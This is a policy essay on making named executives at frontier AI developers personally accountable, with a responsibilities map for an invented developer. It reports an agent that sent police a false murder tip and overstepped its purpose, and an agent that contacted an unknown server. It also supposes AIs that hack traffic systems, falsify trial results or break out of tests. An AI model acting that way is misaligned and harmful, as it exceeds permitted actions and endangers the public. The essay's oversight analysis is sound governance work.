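The evidence for the plan is thin. Its fifty historical examples include the jury and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, but Rosenbacke and colleagues chose them as illustrations and say they do not prove the measures would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The record is still attractive because it is cheap and outsiders can see whether it exists. Its main limitation is that a developer could publish a name and then do nothing when that person ignores a warning.

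### Lawsuits and prison sentences

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that the person responsible should face consequences as well as the company. He cites his experience as co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He was personally liable for their safety, and says this kept him awake at night and made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist. He has also invested in Anthropic and xAI.

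Tsetis would punish executives who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

He is asking for tougher treatment of companies he partly owns, which counts in his favour, but he is only one witness, describing his own conduct. His proposal is also milder than the law he credits with making him careful. American food and drug law, which covers supplements, does not excuse honest ignorance. Punishing only executives who knew of a danger would give them a reason not to look for it. His point about underfunded safety teams avoids this problem, because a regulator can compare a team's budget with the work it was meant to pay for.

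In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that state prosecutors and injured people should take AI companies and their leaders to court. He thinks prosecutors could start with existing laws. He would also like sensible regulation, but does not trust the Trump administration to provide it. His hypothetical cases include an AI that hacks into a city's traffic control system and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies clinical trial results, leading to the approval of a dangerous drug.

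The comparison with drunk driving leaves out the prosecutor's hardest task in such a case, which is to show who behaved criminally. A drunk driver acts alone, but hundreds of people may have trained, tested and released the AI that hacked the traffic lights. This is Thompson's problem of many hands. A responsibilities map would make the task easier, but executives who expected a prosecutor to read the map might word it as vaguely as they could, so a regulator would need the power to reject a vague one.

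*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* describes a proposed penalty for going ahead with artificial superintelligence. Sanders's approach would avoid arguments about how much care was reasonable, because it punishes the activity itself, but it would not address careless work on less advanced models.

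The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has also ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies, according to Pringle (2026) in *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*. He called the OpenAI incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", but that description does not identify which manager is responsible.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed binding rules, but mainly for companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published an outline in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its main elements:

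- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work in each company with roughly the access of an employee.
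- A much more capable model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Neither Stanton's account nor Parekh's (2026) in *AI* mentions any duty on a named executive. Anthropic's earlier proposals also focused on companies. Its June framework included civil penalties tied to a developer's global revenue (Quartz, 2026). In October it suggested that the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

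Amodei's plan gives outsiders more power than "Who Can Say No?" would at first, because a law binds even companies that would refuse to sign a contract. It does less to prevent responsibility from being diffused inside the company. A developer could give the risk assessment to a committee, and if the committee finished late or missed something obvious, the company would be penalized, but no one person would be responsible. Legislators could fix this without changing much else by requiring one executive to sign each assessment and control its budget.

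### A map for an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield, with 3,000 staff, is about to train a new model. Its responsibilities map covers six areas, including the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

| Area | Owner | What the owner can stop | What the owner must be told | Deputy | Challenger |
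|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Head of research | The run, at any point | What the new model may be able to do, and which checks on the last one are unfinished | Deputy head of research | Chief risk officer |
| Internal use | Chief technology officer | All staff access to the model | Results of tests for sabotage, and samples of the model's work | Head of engineering | Head of safety testing |
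| Release | Chief executive | The launch, and customers' access afterwards | Full test results and every written objection | President | Chief risk officer |
| Security of weights | Chief security officer | Anyone's access, including executives' | Intrusion alerts, a list of who has access, and results of staged break-ins | Deputy security chief | Outside security testers |
| Running agents | Chief operations officer | One agent or all of them | The register of agents, and logs the agents cannot edit | Shift manager | Head of safety testing |
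| Incident reporting | Chief risk officer | Any test or agent under investigation | Every unexplained event, within a day | Head of incident response | Head of internal audit |

The chief executive is accountable for release because they could overrule anyone else given that responsibility. If the head of product were accountable, the chief executive could push for an early launch and leave the head of product to answer for it. The head of research is accountable for training, despite wanting the new model to succeed, because that person controls the staff and the computing power. The head of safety testing provides independent challenge and reports to the chief risk officer. The chief executive cannot dismiss the chief risk officer without the consent of the board's safety committee.

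A challenger's objection pauses a decision until the owner replies in writing. If the chief risk officer is not satisfied with the chief executive's reply, the objection goes to the chair of the safety committee. Deputies take over the whole responsibility, including the power to stop, whenever the owner is away.

The map also has to deal with overlapping responsibilities. An agent is a model that staff are using, so the chief technology officer and the chief operations officer might each leave its safety to the other. Larkfield therefore records that the chief technology officer decides whether a model is fit for internal use, and the chief operations officer decides which systems each running copy can access. The head of research cannot let a model help train its successor until the chief technology officer has approved that particular use.

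*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic agent tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic seems to have discovered this only months later, when it reviewed its logs. At Larkfield, the agent's stated purpose in the agent register would presumably not have included contacting the police. The register might have helped, but only if someone had compared the logs with that purpose while the agent was still running, so the map must also assign someone that comparison.

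Suppose an agent under test connects to an unknown server at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The shift manager can suspend the agent without phoning anyone. By Sunday, the head of incident response must ask the person who designed the test whether the test should have produced that connection. If not, the chief risk officer decides which authorities to tell. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed its own incident to the European AI Office, so the European rules may be among those that apply.

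Larkfield's map could shorten a delay like OpenAI's from two months to a weekend, provided the shift manager notices the connection and the test's designer understands it. A company could fill in such a map in an afternoon, so a supervisor should ask when each owner last used the power to stop something.

### Six conditions for copying the regime

Whether Larkfield's map would be any use to a regulator depends on six conditions that aviation and finance meet to different degrees.

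| Condition | Aviation | Finance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable decisions | Yes, within the approved activities | Mostly, through statements and maps | Clear for release, less clear for earlier choices |
| Real control | Yes, the manager has authority over funding | Expected, but with no detailed test | Chief executives have it, safety officers may not |
| Agreed standard of care | Detailed rules and an approved manual | Reasonable steps, with few decided cases | Only fragments |
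| Outside supervisor | Can ground an airline | Can refuse a senior appointment | Some power to block models, but unsettled |
| Credible sanction | Mainly on the organisation | Personal fines and bans, rarely used | On companies only |
| Time to check | Usually, because an aircraft can wait | Usually, except for automated decisions | Short |

The decisions that made a model dangerous may be much harder to identify than its release, which has a date. They could include hundreds of small choices about data and training that did not look like safety decisions. The SMCR handles this better than a decision record alone would, because it assigns responsibility for whole areas of work, including choices nobody thought to record. Larkfield could use the map to assign areas and the record to document the most important decisions within them.

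Aviation's test of control over money would transfer well, but at an AI developer it should also cover computing power, which is often the scarcest resource. If safety testers have to ask the head of research for time on chips, the chief risk officer does not really control the testing. A regulator could ask the developer to set aside computing power for safety testing, like the allocated budget in aviation.

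The standard of care is less developed. US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty would fall on companies, but a regulator could later apply the same standard to the executive in charge of each step.

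The policy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Executives can hardly prepare to meet criteria that nobody has published. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under OpenAI's proposal, the government's evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed their deadline. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. None of these forms of outside supervision involves assessing whether an individual is fit to make safety decisions.

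Legislators could create a personal sanction quickly, as the British Parliament did for bankers, but making it credible would take longer. A fine worth a few weeks' pay would mean little to a founder with billions of dollars in shares, so a ban from running a frontier developer would probably matter more.

Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and an independent review takes 90. After 360 days, the developer has built six models and a single review team has finished reviewing three. A second team would prevent the backlog from growing, but each review would still end 30 days after the next model was ready. Besides hiring more reviewers, the developer must therefore wait for each review or make it quicker without making it worse.

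Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes. If a proper check takes 60 days, an executive who has only 14 can meet a reasonable-steps standard only by delaying the model's use in that research, and so needs the power to delay it.

### The main objections

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows what a careful AI executive should do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes considerable disagreement about how to measure the risks of frontier AI, when they will arise and how to respond. It is therefore unfair to punish an executive for misjudging whether a model was safe enough, but much less so to punish one for skipping a promised test, giving the board false results or leaving a written warning unanswered. The PRA found that Carlos Abarca should have asked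 for better evidence about a computer migration, and it did not need a complete theory of migrations to reach that finding.

Standards can also grow out of what companies already do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) challenges the idea that voluntary commitments are unenforceable, and Lawfare explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But this legal risk gives developers a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues had already found many vague promises in safety frameworks. A regulator would therefore need to set some minimum duties itself.

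A different objection is that no penalty could match a catastrophe. Suppose an executive stands to gain $20 million by skipping a test, and skipping it creates a 1% chance of disaster. A penalty that applied only after the disaster would have to exceed $2 billion to outweigh the gain, and the executive may not have $2 billion or may not expect anyone to survive to collect it. If an inspector had a 50% chance of noticing the missing test, a penalty for skipping it would only have to exceed $40 million. Noema makes a related argument that since the law cannot make companies pay for an uninsurable catastrophe, it should penalise them for creating the risk when smaller harms reveal it. Personal accountability could go further by punishing a skipped check that has not yet harmed anyone.

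A founder whom the board cannot effectively remove, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, is also hard to discipline. A regulator could still ban such a founder from running the company, since the ban would not depend on the board. The PRA already treats large shareholders as senior managers if they influence a British firm's daily management, and a rule like this would prevent a banned founder from giving orders without a job title. The law would also have to stop the founder from using their votes to install an obedient successor. It is doubtful that a government would enforce such a ban against the head of a company it relies on, and no rule can guarantee in advance that it would.

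Competition from foreign developers is a stronger reason for hesitation. A country can require foreign companies that do business there to name an accountable person, much as the SMCR covers some executives at overseas parent companies. It cannot do this to a developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download. Amodei would slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips and data centres, but that would not make anyone in China more accountable. The strength of the objection depends on how much the regime would delay developers. Naming owners and writing records might take a few days, which would hardly affect a developer's lead, but a stop could last months. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the stops take effect only once a set number of developers had signed up.

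Amodei can already decide whether Anthropic releases a model, and recording his decision and giving other people the right to object would limit that power. Some people worry that named accountability would instead concentrate power, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against entrusting so much of it to Amodei. The greater danger is that the outside supervisor could block a model for political reasons or to help a competitor. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add published reasons for overriding a stop, a quick appeal, and a time limit on emergency stops that only an independent body could extend.

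Cautious people might also refuse the job, leaving it to those who worry less about a disaster. Suppose two candidates for Larkfield's chief risk officer would each lose $50 million if a disaster happened on their watch. One thinks the chance of a disaster is 10%, which makes the expected loss $5 million. The other thinks it is 0.1%, which makes the expected loss $50,000. A salary premium of $2 million would attract only the second candidate.

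This is a good argument against punishing people for outcomes alone. Under a reasonable-steps test, both candidates could expect to avoid a penalty by doing the job properly, although the cautious one might still fear a long investigation. Larkfield could reduce that fear by paying for legal advice and letting the officer take concerns directly to the board. The PRA's survey on filling senior posts is mildly reassuring, but senior managers at banks were not being asked to answer for a technology that might escape human control.

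### Making the company pay instead

Legislators could instead make developers strictly liable for harm, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), proposes. The bill would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The totals can come from one event or from any 12-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models that are capable of catastrophic harm and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and it exempts the businesses and people who use them.

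The full text from the Future of Life Institute (2026) makes all frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly liable. A victim could claim the whole amount from one developer, which could then recover a share from each of the others based on how much they contributed to the harm. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

Strict liability can do several things that a senior managers regime cannot. It compensates victims, who get nothing when an executive is banned. It does not require a regulator to know which precautions were reasonable, and it gives developers a reason to look for better ones than the rules demand. Victims would also not have to work out who made the mistake inside a company whose records they cannot see, although they would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

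Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would save money by refusing a $20 billion precaution that removed the whole risk. A proposal in Lawfare would make the other frontier developers jointly liable for whatever the responsible company could not pay. That would give them a reason to watch one another, though a large enough disaster could exceed their combined wealth.

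Kahn also argues that strict liability might not work, might discourage companies from sharing open models, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The Future of Life Institute's bill illustrates the effect on open models. It would make a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after it released a model's weights. Since the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, it would be safer keeping the weights private.

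A regulator can act earlier under a senior managers regime. If a Larkfield agent broke out of a test and did $50,000 of damage to another company's server, the model bill would not apply, but a regulator could still ask the chief operations officer why nobody had limited the agent's access. The regime could also cover a training run or internal use that had not yet hurt anyone. It also gives a particular person a reason to act on a warning, whereas a payment from the company falls mostly on shareholders who never saw the warning.

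Strict liability and a senior managers regime could also complement each other. When a company must pay for harm regardless of fault, victims do not need an engineer's worried email to win their case, so the company has less reason to discourage staff from writing one. The regulator can then use the email to check whether the named executive responded. This advantage would shrink if victims could claim extra damages for recklessness, because the email could help them prove it.

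*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the opposite trade. Developers could choose to be certified by a government-authorised private body, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This might persuade reluctant companies to accept outside checks, but it would remove much of their financial reason to do more than the certificate requires. Amodei rejects such a bargain, and Parekh reports that under Amodei's plan a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. If legislators did offer the protection, they would have a stronger case for naming the executives who vouch for what the company tells the certifier, and for banning any who lie.
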